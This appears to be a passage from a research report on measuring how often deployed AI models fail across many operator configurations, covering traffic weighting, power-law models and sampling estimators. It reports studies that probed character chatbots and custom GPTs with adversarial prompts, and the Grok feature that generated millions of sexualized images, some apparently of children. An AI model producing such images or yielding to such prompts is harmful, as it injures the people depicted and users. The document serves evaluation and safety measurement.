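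Intercom is an example of the reverse. It sells other businesses a customer-service agent called Fin, which is built partly on OpenAI's models and resolves millions of queries a month. Intercom is a single customer of OpenAI, and there would be a single configuration if every business used Fin with identical settings. But each business probably adds its own documents and rules, in which case there are as many configurations as businesses, and OpenAI has no contract with any of these businesses.

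The number of configurations each customer runs affects how much testing an evaluator has to do. Suppose a hypothetical provider has 1,000 customers, and the top ten account for 80% of its traffic. If each of the ten runs a single application, ten tests cover 80% of conversations. If each runs 4,000 configurations, as BBVA does, that 80% is spread over 40,000 configurations, an average of 0.002% each. Ramp's figure is compatible with both cases, so an evaluator can't use it to tell whether testing a few configurations would be enough.

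OpenAI gives one figure for how much business use is customized. In late 2025, about 20% of messages in ChatGPT Enterprise went through a custom GPT or a Project, which is a workspace with its own instructions and files. Most of the other 80% presumably went to something close to the default. Weekly users of GPTs and Projects had grown about nineteenfold that year, so the 20% figure may already be out of date.

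Customized use also appears to be more concentrated than overall use. Firms at the 95th percentile sent about seven times as many messages to GPTs as the median firm, but only twice as many messages overall. If that pattern holds elsewhere, an evaluator who assumes that customized traffic is spread across customers like total traffic would underweight the heaviest customizers.

Consumer platforms show the spread more directly, because some of them display a count for each configuration. Character.AI, a site where people create chatbot characters, has more than 3 million characters, and the median character has had 373 interactions. The BBC reported in January 2024 that users had sent 282 million messages to one of the most popular, the video-game character Raiden Shogun. The less popular half of the characters have had at most 373 interactions each, so their combined total is at most about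 560 million, or about twice Raiden Shogun's count. The comparison is rough, since the counts may come from different dates and an interaction may not be exactly one message, but no plausible correction would remove so large a difference between Raiden Shogun and a typical character.

OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish custom GPTs, has likewise displayed a rounded number of conversations for each GPT. Conversations per configuration is the right unit, and few public sources use it. When OpenAI opened the store in January 2024, users had already made more than 3 million GPTs. The counts are totals since publication rather than monthly figures, and GPTs shared only inside a company, like many of BBVA's, don't appear in the store. Neither platform's counts show whether popular configurations fail more often than others.

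An application may also split its traffic among several providers' models. 程 points out that Cursor and GitHub Copilot both let users choose among models from several companies. Anthropic sees only the requests that reach Claude, and an evaluator who weighted Claude's failure rate by all of Cursor's conversations would count failures that belong to other models. Operators can also move their traffic between models, so weights from even six months ago could be badly wrong. Sacra notes that Cursor now has its own model, built on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and that the legal software company Spellbook moved much of its model spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. Customers outside Anthropic's top five also brought in a larger share of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (79%) than over the first nine months (about 75%).

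### What the provider can see

The provider is in the best position to count the traffic to each configuration. Its billing records show how much each account uses each model. Each request normally includes its system prompt, so the provider could in principle group requests with the same system prompt and count each group as one configuration.

Operators often insert the date, the user's name or retrieved documents into the prompt, so two requests to the same application can contain different text. To group requests by application, a provider would have to strip out the parts that vary or group prompts by their opening lines. Providers that discount repeated input probably already have much of the software for this, because their systems must recognize recently processed text to apply the discount.

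Providers can also connect some harmful use to particular accounts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate of the revenue from customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, which comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion in nine-month revenue. The estimate shows that Anthropic can sort both violations and revenue by account, which is a large part of what a traffic-weighted estimate requires. The percentage is not a failure rate, because a customer can break commercial terms without harming anyone, most of what a flagged customer does may be harmless, and the estimate leaves out violators whom Anthropic has not found.

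Measuring failures in customers' conversations raises privacy questions, but a provider can do some of it without employees reading the conversations. For *Enterprise signals*, OpenAI used automated systems to classify a sample of more than 10 million enterprise messages by type of work, and no employee reviewed customers' messages. A provider could use a similar classifier to look for failures. OpenAI's published failure rates for ChatGPT leave out API traffic and business accounts.

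Contracts also limit what a provider can see. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer some business customers terms under which the provider does not keep the text of requests and replies. The provider would still have the token counts it needs for billing, but it could not grade last month's conversations.

### What cloud resale hides

龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, reports that sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. McEachran puts the share at 48% for the first nine months of 2026.

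Anthropic sometimes has its own contract with a customer who pays through a cloud, so it may know who the customer is. But Amazon has stated in the documentation for Bedrock, its service for renting out Claude and other companies' models, that the models' makers cannot see customers' prompts or the replies. If that applies to most cloud sales, Anthropic may be unable to read the system prompts and conversations behind a substantial part of its revenue, and would need the cloud providers' help to estimate failure rates there.

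Cloud sales also distort comparisons between providers. According to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, Anthropic is understood to count the full price of some cloud sales as revenue, while OpenAI counts certain sales only after the cloud provider has taken its share. 龙 relays a Reuters calculation that about 16 cents of each dollar Anthropic earned through the clouds in 2025 went to Amazon or Google, or $351 million in all. Subtracting that amount from both cloud sales and total revenue would lower the clouds' share of revenue from 47% to about 43%, even though usage would be the same. This accounting difference would skew any attempt to use revenue to judge whether people use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models more.

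### What operators and outsiders can see

Operators see much that providers can't. A bank, for example, knows whether a customer who got a wrong answer about overdrafts then paid a fee, complained or closed the account. The bank may also run a filter that blocks harmful replies before customers see them. A provider that grades the model's raw output would count those replies as failures even though they reached nobody. The provider may also miss real failures, such as a reply that looks fine but quotes last year's fees. But each operator sees only its own application, and a small deployment may never produce a failure.

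Some operators see only part of what happens even with their own product. A company like Intercom sells to businesses that deal with the final customers, so it may not hear about a bad outcome that the business knows about. To connect a system prompt, a conversation and its consequences, someone would have to combine records from the provider, the operator and sometimes a cloud company. These companies have commercial reasons not to share their records, and privacy law may restrict what they can share.

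Researchers and regulators outside these companies have to rely on company reports, press accounts of financial filings, rankings from services like OpenRouter, and counts on public storefronts. They can sometimes learn that an application is popular, and occasionally they have its leaked system prompt, but rarely both for the same application. Public collections of chat logs can substitute for private conversations for some kinds of use, but they don't show how traffic is divided among operators.

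### What companies have to count

European law comes closest to requiring a count of the businesses that use a model. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including evaluating the model, reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. A model falls into this class if its capabilities are high enough, which the Act presumes when training used more than a set amount of computation. The European Commission can also designate a model under criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of registered end-users and whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's market. The Act presumes a high impact once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union.

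The business threshold counts business users regardless of how much they use the model. Ten thousand firms that each tried a model once would meet it. A companion app with 5 million conversations a month would count as one business user, the same as a firm that signed up and never came back. The threshold is a reasonable way to find models that many businesses depend on, and large providers may well pass it (OpenAI had more than a million business customers worldwide by late 2025). But a regulator can't tell from the number of business users how a model's traffic is divided among them.

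Voluntary disclosure doesn't fill the gap. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard led by researchers at Stanford University, grades AI companies on how much they reveal about their flagship models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in the 2025 edition, but the researchers had added companies and changed some questions, so the fall doesn't mean that every company became more secretive. Companies were most opaque about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release and with what effects. Estimating total harm requires information from the last of these categories.

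## When does one heavily used configuration cause most of the harm, and when do many small ones?

Where most failures happen depends on how often each application fails as well as how much traffic it gets. A busy application can fail so rarely that thousands of quiet ones together produce more failures. A provider can fix one busy application by working with its operator, but fixing thousands of small ones requires a change that reaches them all.

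### The condition for dominance

A group of configurations dominates if it causes more than half of all failures. Suppose the group has a share *w* of the traffic and a traffic-weighted failure rate *g*, and all other configurations together have a failure rate *h*. The group dominates when

*w* × *g* > (1 − *w*) × *h*

or, rearranged,

*g* / *h* > (1 − *w*) / *w*

The left side is the group's relative failure rate, which is its failure rate per conversation divided by the rate for everything else. The right side depends only on traffic. A group with half the traffic dominates if its failure rate is higher than the rest's. A group with 5% of the traffic needs a rate more than 19 times as high, and a group with 1% needs one more than 99 times as high.

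In the invented month with four groups, no group dominates, meaning that none causes more failures than the other three combined. The companion app has 5% of the traffic and causes 26% of the failures. It fails 20 times per 100,000 conversations and would have to fail more than 58 times to dominate, because all other traffic fails about 3 times per 100,000. The 20,000 small deployments have 15% of the traffic and cause 38% of the failures, more than any other group. They fail 10 times per 100,000 conversations and would have to fail more than 16 times to dominate. With the severity weights from the earlier example, however, the companion app does dominate.

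The result also depends on how the evaluator groups deployments. Adding members to a group can only raise its share of failures, so the small deployments outrank the companion app partly because 20,000 of them are counted in one row. It makes sense to group deployments when a single action can reach all of them, such as a new safeguard for every account below a certain size.

### When traffic falls steadily with rank

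Real configurations vary widely in traffic, and a power law is a simple way to describe that range. In this model, the configuration with the *r*-th most traffic has traffic proportional to 1/*r*ˢ, and a larger exponent *s* means that traffic falls more steeply with rank. The configuration at rank 100 has a hundredth of the busiest one's traffic if *s* is 1, and a thousandth if *s* is 1.5.

The configuration at rank *r* gets a share of traffic equal to 1/*r*ˢ divided by the sum of 1/*r*ˢ over all ranks. With 100,000 configurations and an exponent of 1, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is about 12.09, so the busiest configuration gets 1/12.09, or 8.3%, of the traffic. With an exponent of 1.5, the sum is about 2.61, and the busiest configuration gets 38%.

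In the table below, "needed" is the ratio of a group's failure rate to everyone else's at which the group would cause half of all failures.

| Group | Traffic, exponent 1 | Needed | Traffic, exponent 1.5 | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest configuration | 8.3% | 11 | 38% | 1.6 |
| Top 100 | 43% | 1.3 | 93% | 0.08 |
| Ranks 101 to 10,000 | 38% | 1.6 | 6.9% | 14 |
| Least-used 90% | 19% | 4.3 | 0.5% | 190 |

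With an exponent of 1, the least-used 90% of configurations could plausibly cause most of the harm. They would have to fail 4.3 times as often as the busier ones, and the small deployments in the invented month already fail 3.5 times as often as the rest. With an exponent of 1.5, the least-used 90% would have to fail 190 times as often. If the busier configurations failed 4 times per 100,000 conversations, the least-used ones would have to fail about 760 times. That might happen if many of them were tools for fraud, but ordinary carelessness probably wouldn't be enough.

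The exponent strongly affects how traffic is spread across bands of ranks, where each band is ten times as wide as the one before. With an exponent of 1, ranks 101 to 1,000, 1,001 to 10,000 and 10,001 to 100,000 each get about 19% of the traffic, because each band has ten times as many configurations as the one before but about a tenth of the traffic per configuration. With an exponent of 1.5, traffic per configuration falls by a factor of about 32 from one band to the next, so each band gets only about a third as much traffic as the one before and would need about three times the failure rate to contribute as many failures.

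If usage falls with rank as 1/*r*ˢ and failure rates rise as *r*ᵇ, the number of failures at rank *r* is proportional to 1/*r*ˢ⁻ᵇ. When *s* − *b* is greater than 1, each band contributes fewer failures than the one before it, so the most heavily used configurations matter most. When it is less than 1, each band contributes more, and with enough configurations the small ones together account for most of the failures.

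The number of configurations also matters when the exponent is 1. Increasing it from 100,000 to 3 million raises the share of traffic outside the top 100 from 57% to 67%. With an exponent of 1.5, the same increase raises that share only from 7.4% to 7.6%.

Public figures give only a rough idea of the real exponent. Among 100,000 configurations, an exponent of about 1.15 would give the top 1% about 80% of the traffic. In Ramp's data, the top 1% of customers account for about the same share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's enterprise revenue. The least-used 90% of configurations would then get about 8% of the traffic, and would cause most of the harm only if they failed more than 11 times as often as the rest. On Character.AI, the gap between the median character and one of the most popular implies an exponent close to 1. Both estimates are limited, because spending is an imperfect measure of traffic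 and two characters are too few to show that the whole platform follows a power law. If the real exponent is near 1, though, either the few heavily used configurations or the many small ones could cause most of the harm, and an evaluator can't tell which without measuring failure rates.

### What each fix would prevent

Deciding what to fix depends on how many failures each fix would prevent, as well as on which group causes the most. A fix prevents a number of failures equal to the traffic it reaches times the drop in the failure rate. In the invented month, the default configuration fails once per 100,000 conversations, so that rate is a natural target for the other configurations.

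| Fix | Failures prevented per month | Operators who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the companion app to the default's rate | 950 | 1 |
| Bring the forty mid-size apps to the default's rate | 600 | 40 |
| Bring all small deployments to the default's rate | 1,350 | 20,000 |
| Change the model so that every configuration fails a quarter less often | 975 | 0 |

Fixing all the small deployments would prevent the most failures, if that is feasible. Each fix prevents 0.0675 failures a month, so a provider that contacted operators one at a time would need to fix about 14,000 small deployments to prevent as many failures as fixing the companion app would. A safeguard that the provider switches on for all small accounts would prevent as many if it worked in about 70% of them.

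Each small operator has only about one failure every 13 months, so it has little evidence of a problem and is unlikely to ask for help. If failures occur independently, about 41% of these operators have none in a year. In a typical month, roughly 1,450 of the 20,000 have at least one, and only about 50 have two or more. An operator who sees one bad answer in a year could reasonably put it down to bad luck.

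The companion app's operator, by contrast, has about 33 failures a day and should be able to find them in complaints and transcripts. The small deployments together have about 50 a day, but only someone who can combine their records would notice. The provider is the obvious one to do this, where its contracts and the cloud companies let it read the conversations.

Some of these reductions in harm may not be achievable. The companion app may fail more often partly because more of its users are in distress, and a better system prompt doesn't change that. Severity can also change which fix prevents more harm. If a companion-app failure counts five times as much as one in a small deployment, fixing the app prevents 4,750 units of harm, compared with 1,350 for fixing all the small deployments.

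### Many people at small risk

Public health has long faced a similar choice between treating the few people at high risk and slightly lowering everyone's risk. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) argued that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few at high risk.

Rose's example was Down's syndrome and the mother's age. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, at 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they accounted for 51% of the cases because they had 78% of the births. Mothers aged 40 and over had about twenty times that risk, but with only 1% of the births they accounted for 13% of the cases. The dominance condition gives the same result. A group with 78% of the births accounts for most of the cases if its risk is more than 0.28 times everyone else's, and here it is about 0.29 times.

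Rose's "high-risk" strategy screens a population and treats the most susceptible people. It suits those individuals, motivates both patients and doctors, and spends limited money where the need is greatest. But screening is expensive, most people with risk factors stay well for years, and the underlying causes remain, so each generation has to be screened again. The "population" strategy tries to lower everyone's risk. Using heart disease data from the American town of Framingham, Rose calculated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would cut deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30%.

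Changing the model so that every configuration fails a quarter less often is a population strategy, and in the invented month it prevents slightly more failures than fixing the worst application. Measures that greatly benefit a population often do little for each person who takes part, which Rose called the prevention paradox. He warned that this weakens their motivation. Similarly, a small operator who rewrites a system prompt prevents about one failure every 15 months, so few operators have much reason to do it unless the provider makes it effortless.

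Rose also pointed out that the hardest cause to find is one that affects everyone. If everybody smoked twenty cigarettes a day, studies comparing people with and without lung cancer would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Similarly, comparing configurations of one model can reveal which system prompts make failures more common, but not a weakness that the model has under all of them. To find that, an evaluator has to compare different models or different versions of the same one.

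A change that reaches everyone can also do harm that outweighs its benefit. Rose cites a trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one patient in 1,000 a year. The nearest equivalent in a model is unnecessary refusal. Suppose the change that prevents 975 failures also makes the model refuse a harmless request in one more conversation in every 1,000. Over 100 million conversations, that adds 100,000 wrongly refused requests. The change may still be worthwhile if the failures are grave, but the provider has to count the added refusals as well as the prevented failures.

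The analogy fails because "small risk" means something different in each case. Rose's many low-risk people each have a small chance of becoming ill. Their closest counterpart in the invented month is the default configuration, whose 60 million conversations each carry a low risk and together produce only 15% of the failures. A small deployment has few failures because it has few conversations, and each of those conversations is ten times as risky as one with the default. The small deployments are therefore a high-risk group spread over 20,000 operators. Fixing them requires help aimed at that group, as in a high-risk strategy, but delivered on the scale of a population strategy.

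Configurations also differ far more than patients do in how much each contributes to the total. A single companion app can account for a quarter of a model's failures, while no patient accounts for anything close to that share of a country's heart disease. Finding and fixing the worst configurations can therefore reduce the total much more than treating the highest-risk patients can in medicine.

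### Do popular configurations fail more often?

Whether one heavily used configuration or many small ones cause most of the harm depends partly on whether failure rates rise or fall with traffic. This relationship also determines the sign of the covariance in the formula for the two averages. Two large-scale studies have compared popular and less popular configurations, and their results suggest opposite trends.

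In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson tested 16 websites where people publish AI characters for others to talk to. The sites ranged from Character.AI, with more than 100 million visits a month, to one with about 500,000. On each site, they chose the 100 most popular characters, by number of chats or messages, and 100 others at random from the default listing.

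They then took 5,000 questions from an existing safety benchmark, covering 16 kinds of harm such as fraud and toxic content. They split the questions at random into 100 lists of 50 and gave one list to each popular character. They reshuffled the questions and did the same with the random characters, so each set of 100 characters answered all 5,000 questions once. They asked each question in a new chat, and a grading model rated each answer as safe or unsafe.

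Popular characters gave a larger share of unsafe answers on 13 of the 16 sites, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. The largest gaps in the average share were about 10 percentage points.

That gap is small compared with the gaps in traffic. Across all the sites, characters answered 65.1% of the questions unsafely. If popular characters failed 70% of the time and random ones 60%, the popular ones would fail about 1.17 times as often. Even if the popular ones had nearly all of a site's traffic, an evaluator who weighted every character equally would underestimate the traffic-weighted rate by only about 10 points. The default listing may also favor characters that are already popular. If so, the study compares the most popular characters with moderately popular ones and leaves out most of the rarely used ones.

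Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safety measures could make popular characters less appealing, which would give the sites a reason not to adopt them. Adult content may be part of the explanation. On every site that separates adult characters from others, the adult ones gave more unsafe answers overall, even though the researchers did not count adult content as unsafe. If adult characters are also more popular, popularity itself may have little effect on how often a character gives unsafe answers.

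The study also found that characters on the same site differ in safety by more than chance would produce. If all of a site's characters were equally safe, the numbers of unsafe answers across the lists of 50 questions would follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of one biased coin. The numbers did not follow that distribution on any of the 16 sites. A classifier could identify the less safe characters with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect and both false alarms and missed cases lower the score. A provider could use this approach to flag risky small deployments without testing every one.

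In OpenAI's GPT Store, more popular GPTs seem to be somewhat safer. For *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025), Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues drew a random 5% sample from a dataset of 349,000 custom GPTs and kept the 14,904 that were still available. They sent GPTs seven types of adversarial prompts and recorded which types worked on each GPT. Judging by the counts behind the study's percentages, they tested only about 4,650 GPTs, partly because they took just 200 from each of two catch-all categories.

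They sorted the GPTs in most categories into the most popular 35%, the middle 30% and the least popular 35%, and concluded that less popular GPTs were generally more vulnerable. The differences look modest next to the variation between types of prompt:

| Popularity | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 0.63% | 99.25% |
| Middle | 2.11% | 99.13% |
| Least popular | 1.87% | 98.19% |

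Some prompts worked on nearly every GPT and others on almost none, at every level of popularity. GPTs of medium popularity were often more vulnerable than the least popular ones, so vulnerability did not fall steadily as popularity rose.

The popularity measure in this study also only partly reflects traffic. Ogundoyin and colleagues gave the number of conversations a weight of about 33% in their score, and reviews and ratings make up nearly all the rest. They wanted a ranking that developers could not easily inflate, so some GPTs with 25,000 conversations rank above one with 50,000. An evaluator who wants to weight by traffic would need to sort the same results by conversations alone.

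Most of the configurations in the sample are probably small. The 14,904 GPTs had about 18 million conversations in total since their release, or roughly 1,200 each. At the invented rate for small deployments, 10 failures per 100,000 conversations, the average GPT would have had 0.12 failures in that time. A few heavily used GPTs usually pull up an average like this, so a typical GPT would have had even fewer.

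The two studies examined different products, so their findings don't contradict each other. People who use character sites may prefer characters with fewer limits, while a popular business or research GPT may come from a developer who put more work into it. The data don't directly support either explanation, but together they suggest that an evaluator shouldn't assume the relationship between popularity and harm has the same direction in different kinds of application.

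A difference of this size would change the total only a little. In the power-law example with exponent 1, the top 100 configurations have 43% of the traffic. If they failed 1.2 times as often as the others, they would cause 47% of the failures. If the others failed 1.2 times as often as the top 100, the top 100 would cause 39%.

Failure rates could differ much more between configurations in real use than in these two studies, which both used benchmarks of risky or hostile prompts. If one group fails on 60% of the questions, another can fail at most 1.7 times as often. In ordinary use, failures may occur in only a few of every 100,000 conversations, so one group could fail many times as often as another. The studies also gave popular and unpopular configurations the same questions, though the real users of each may ask for very different things.

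### One image feature on X

In a well-documented case from the winter of 2025–26, one heavily used feature on the social network X produced millions of objectionable images. Elon Musk announced the feature in late December 2025. It let X users edit posted images in one click with Grok, a chatbot made by his AI company, xAI. Many people used it to sexualize photos of women and children, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. xAI, which owns X, both trains the model and runs the product, so it is both provider and operator in this case.

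The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) analyzed a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced between December 29 and January 8. An AI tool labeled 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized, which implies about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, or 190 a minute. The sample contained 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

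Sampling error is small for the larger figure. With a sample of 20,000 images, the 95% margin is about ±0.7 percentage points, or ±30,000 images. The figure for children is based on only 101 sampled images, so its margin is about ±4,500 images, or nearly 20% of the estimate.

Labeling errors could matter more than sampling error. The Center reports an F1 score of 95% for its tool. If all of the tool's mistakes were false alarms, the true share would be about 59%, and if they were all missed images, it would be about 72%. The total could therefore be from 2.7 million to 3.3 million, a range about ten times as wide as the one from sampling error. If the two kinds of mistake roughly cancel out, the estimate of 3 million is about right.

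The definition of a sexualized image affects the count even more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted photorealistic people in underwear or swimwear as well as people in sexual poses. It did not examine users' prompts, so it could not tell how many of the people pictured had consented or whether the original images were already sexualized.

Other groups used different definitions and got lower shares. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), Conger, Freedman and Thompson conservatively estimated that at least 41% of 4.4 million images posted in nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analyzed more than 20,000 images and found that 53% showed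 people in minimal attire. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. That is well below the Center's average of about 11,400, but it covers a single day and uses a different definition. In all four counts, such images were a large part of what the feature produced.

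A configuration that fails this often can dominate with very little traffic. Suppose 65% of a feature's outputs are failures, and everything else the model does fails 4 times per 100,000 requests. By the dominance condition, the feature causes most of the failures once it handles more than about one in 16,000 of the model's requests.

Traffic to the feature also rose very quickly. Conger and colleagues report that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31, when Musk shared some images it had edited, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from that date. Even if the share of sexualized images had stayed the same, their number would have grown about 14-fold. An evaluator who used traffic weights from mid-December would have badly underestimated the total for early January.

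Specialized tools for making such images had long existed, but Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the Times that none had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. One of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Videos that build up on a site aren't directly comparable with 11 days of images. Still, a mainstream product can produce far more total harm than a site where almost everything is harmful, even if a smaller share of the product's output is harmful.

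Restricting the one feature had a large effect. On January 8 or 9 (sources differ), X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. The following week, X said the account would no longer produce "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

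These limits applied to Grok's public account, but at the time, users of Grok's own app and website could still make sexual content in private. Such use appears to have been common. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) relays a June report that adult uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Some definitions of failure exclude legal adult content, so this figure can't serve as a failure rate. In September, *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had found Grok still generating banned content. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count of sexualized images for the app and website, so the public account's share of Grok's total is unknown.

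## Which configurations should be tested, and how many conversations on each?

An evaluator can estimate a provider's total failures from a small share of its conversations, without testing every application. They draw conversations at random, grade them, and scale up the number of failures they find. This works if every conversation has some chance of entering the sample and the evaluator knows that chance.

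The conversations can come from the provider's logs, or testers can hold new ones with a copy of each application. Grading 10,000 logged conversations costs about the same whether they come from one application or thousands. New conversations cost more when they involve many applications, because testers need each operator's system prompt, documents and tools.

### Three ways to draw a sample

The simplest design draws conversations uniformly from all traffic. Each application then appears in proportion to its use, so the share of failures in the sample estimates the traffic-weighted failure rate. In the invented month of 100 million conversations, a uniform sample of 100,000 would include about 60,000 from the default configuration and 15,000 from small deployments. Those 15,000 would come from about 10,500 deployments, which is manageable when sampling from logs but far too many for testers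 to rebuild.

Testers can instead draw configurations at random, with probability proportional to traffic, and hold the same number of conversations for each draw. A configuration with twice the traffic is twice as likely to be drawn, so the plain average of the measured failure rates estimates the traffic-weighted rate. If testers make 200 draws and allow repeats, about 120 land on the default, 10 on the companion app, 40 on mid-size apps and 30 on small deployments. They set up the default and the companion app only once each, so they need at most about 70 configurations.

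Selecting configurations with equal probability would usually miss the default, which accounts for 60% of the traffic. A sample of 200 from the 20,042 configurations would include it only 1% of the time. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a milder version of this error on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects of very different sizes. Selecting projects with equal probability underestimated the average score on the whole benchmark by 3 to 4 percentage points.

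A stratified design sorts traffic into groups, called strata, and sets the number of tests for each. Billing records make it easy to group configurations by size. Grouping them by type, such as companions, coding tools and customer service, takes more work but may better separate high failure rates from low ones. Either way, the evaluator can give each group enough tests for its own estimate.

Grouping alone barely improves the estimate of the total when failures are rare. If each group's share of tests matches its share of traffic, the variance of the estimate (its average squared error) is less than 0.01% lower than with a uniform draw in the invented month. Nearly all the randomness comes from whether a particular conversation fails, rather than which group it belongs to. To gain precision, the evaluator has to test some groups more than their share of traffic and then correct for this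 in the estimate.

### Weighting each failure by its chance of selection

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator makes this correction by dividing each observed failure by its chance of entering the sample:

estimated total = Σ 1 / *πⱼ*

The sum is over the failures in the sample, and *πⱼ* is the chance of sampling conversation *j*. A failure with a 1 in 50 chance counts as 50 failures, because on average 49 others like it were left out of the sample. To estimate harm instead, the evaluator replaces the 1 in the numerator with the failure's severity.

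Suppose an evaluator grades 1.8 million conversations from the invented month:

| Group | Graded | Chance of selection | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default configuration | 600,000 | 1 in 100 | 7 | 700 |
| One companion app | 500,000 | 1 in 10 | 96 | 960 |
| Forty mid-size apps | 400,000 | 1 in 50 | 14 | 700 |
| Small deployments | 300,000 | 1 in 50 | 33 | 1,650 |
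| Total | 1.8 million | | 150 | 4,010 |

The estimate of 4,010 is close to the real 3,900. Without the weights, 150 failures in 1.8 million conversations would give a rate of 8.3 per 100,000, more than twice the real rate, because the sample contains so many companion-app conversations.

The 95% margin of error is about ±860. The default's seven failures contribute about eight times as much variance as the companion app's 96, because each default failure adds 100 to the estimate and each companion app failure adds only 10.

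The estimator is unbiased, meaning that over many repeated samples it averages to the true total. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds for any grouping and any division of tests among the groups, as long as every group gets at least one test. A poor division of tests therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't push it systematically up or down.

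### How to divide the tests among groups

The statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule in 1934 for dividing a fixed number of tests so that the variance is as small as possible. Each group gets tests in proportion to its traffic times the standard deviation of its outcomes:

*n_h* ∝ *N_h* × *S_h*

Here *N_h* is the group's traffic and *n_h* is its number of tests. If each conversation is scored as pass or fail, the standard deviation *S_h* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the failure rate. When failures are rare, this is almost exactly √*p*.

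| Group | Traffic | Standard deviation | Product | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default configuration | 60 million | 0.0032 | 190,000 | 35% |
| One companion app | 5 million | 0.0141 | 71,000 | 13% |
| Forty mid-size apps | 20 million | 0.0063 | 126,000 | 24% |
| Small deployments | 15 million | 0.0100 | 150,000 | 28% |

*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows how to reach this division one test at a time. If a group already has *n* tests, another one lowers the variance by an amount proportional to *N*²*S*² / (*n*(*n* + 1)). The evaluator gives each new test to the group where this amount is largest. Each further test in a group lowers the variance by less, so no group takes the whole budget.

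With a million tests, Neyman's division gives a margin of about ±1,050 around the true total of 3,900, compared with ±1,220 for a uniform draw. The uniform draw would need 35% more tests to be as precise.

The best division of tests depends on the goal. With the severity weights from the earlier example (5 for the companion app, 2 for mid-size apps and 1 for the rest), an evaluator estimating total harm would give the companion app 37% of the tests and the default 20%. If tests cost more for some groups than for others, the evaluator divides each group's product by the square root of its cost per test. For example, if a test on a small deployment costs four times as much as any other, the small deployments' share falls from 28% to 16%.

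### Getting rough rates in advance

Neyman's rule requires knowing the failure rates, which the evaluation is supposed to find. Rough guesses are good enough, because the rule uses only the square roots of the rates. If an evaluator guessed that small deployments failed 2.5 times per 100,000 conversations when the true figure was 10, those deployments would get 16% of the tests. The variance would be 10% above the minimum but 19% below that of a uniform draw.

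Rough rates usually come from a pilot, a small first round of tests, but a small pilot can make the allocation of tests worse. If a group has no failures in the pilot, its estimated standard deviation is zero and the rule gives it no further tests. This would happen often with AI failures. A pilot of 10,000 conversations from small deployments would contain one failure on average, and about 37% of such pilots would contain none.

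Morikawa and colleagues simulated an evaluation of five groups with error rates between 2% and 35%. Dividing the tests according to a small pilot, with its results taken at face value, produced an average squared error 4 to 38 times that of the ideal division. Giving every group the same number of tests produced an error only 1.4 to 1.5 times the ideal. Before assigning each test, their own method randomly draws a standard deviation for each group from the range that the data so far allow, so a group that looks safe after only a few tests still gets more. The method's error stayed within about 15% of the ideal.

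A simpler protection, used in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), is to add half an observation to the pilot's count of failures and one to the number of tests, so a pilot of 10,000 tests with no failures gives an estimated rate of 5 per 100,000 instead of zero. Another is to set a minimum number of tests per group, which Morikawa and colleagues recommend partly because a group that hardly affects the average may still matter for fairness or safety.

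A provider may be able to skip the pilot if it has results for its previous model. Liu and colleagues used a weaker model's answers to predict where a stronger model's results would vary most, and needed about 23% fewer graded answers on average for the same precision. They tested this on knowledge and reasoning questions, where errors are common, so the reduction may differ for rare failures.

### Why conversations from one configuration are partly redundant

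An application's conversations all share the same instructions, so each one gives some information about how the others will go. *Mind the GAP* (2026) measured how often models used tools safely under system prompts that were neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 16% to 73%, and Claude's from 74% to 95%. Testing one configuration repeatedly would therefore give a precise estimate for that configuration but a poor one for the others.

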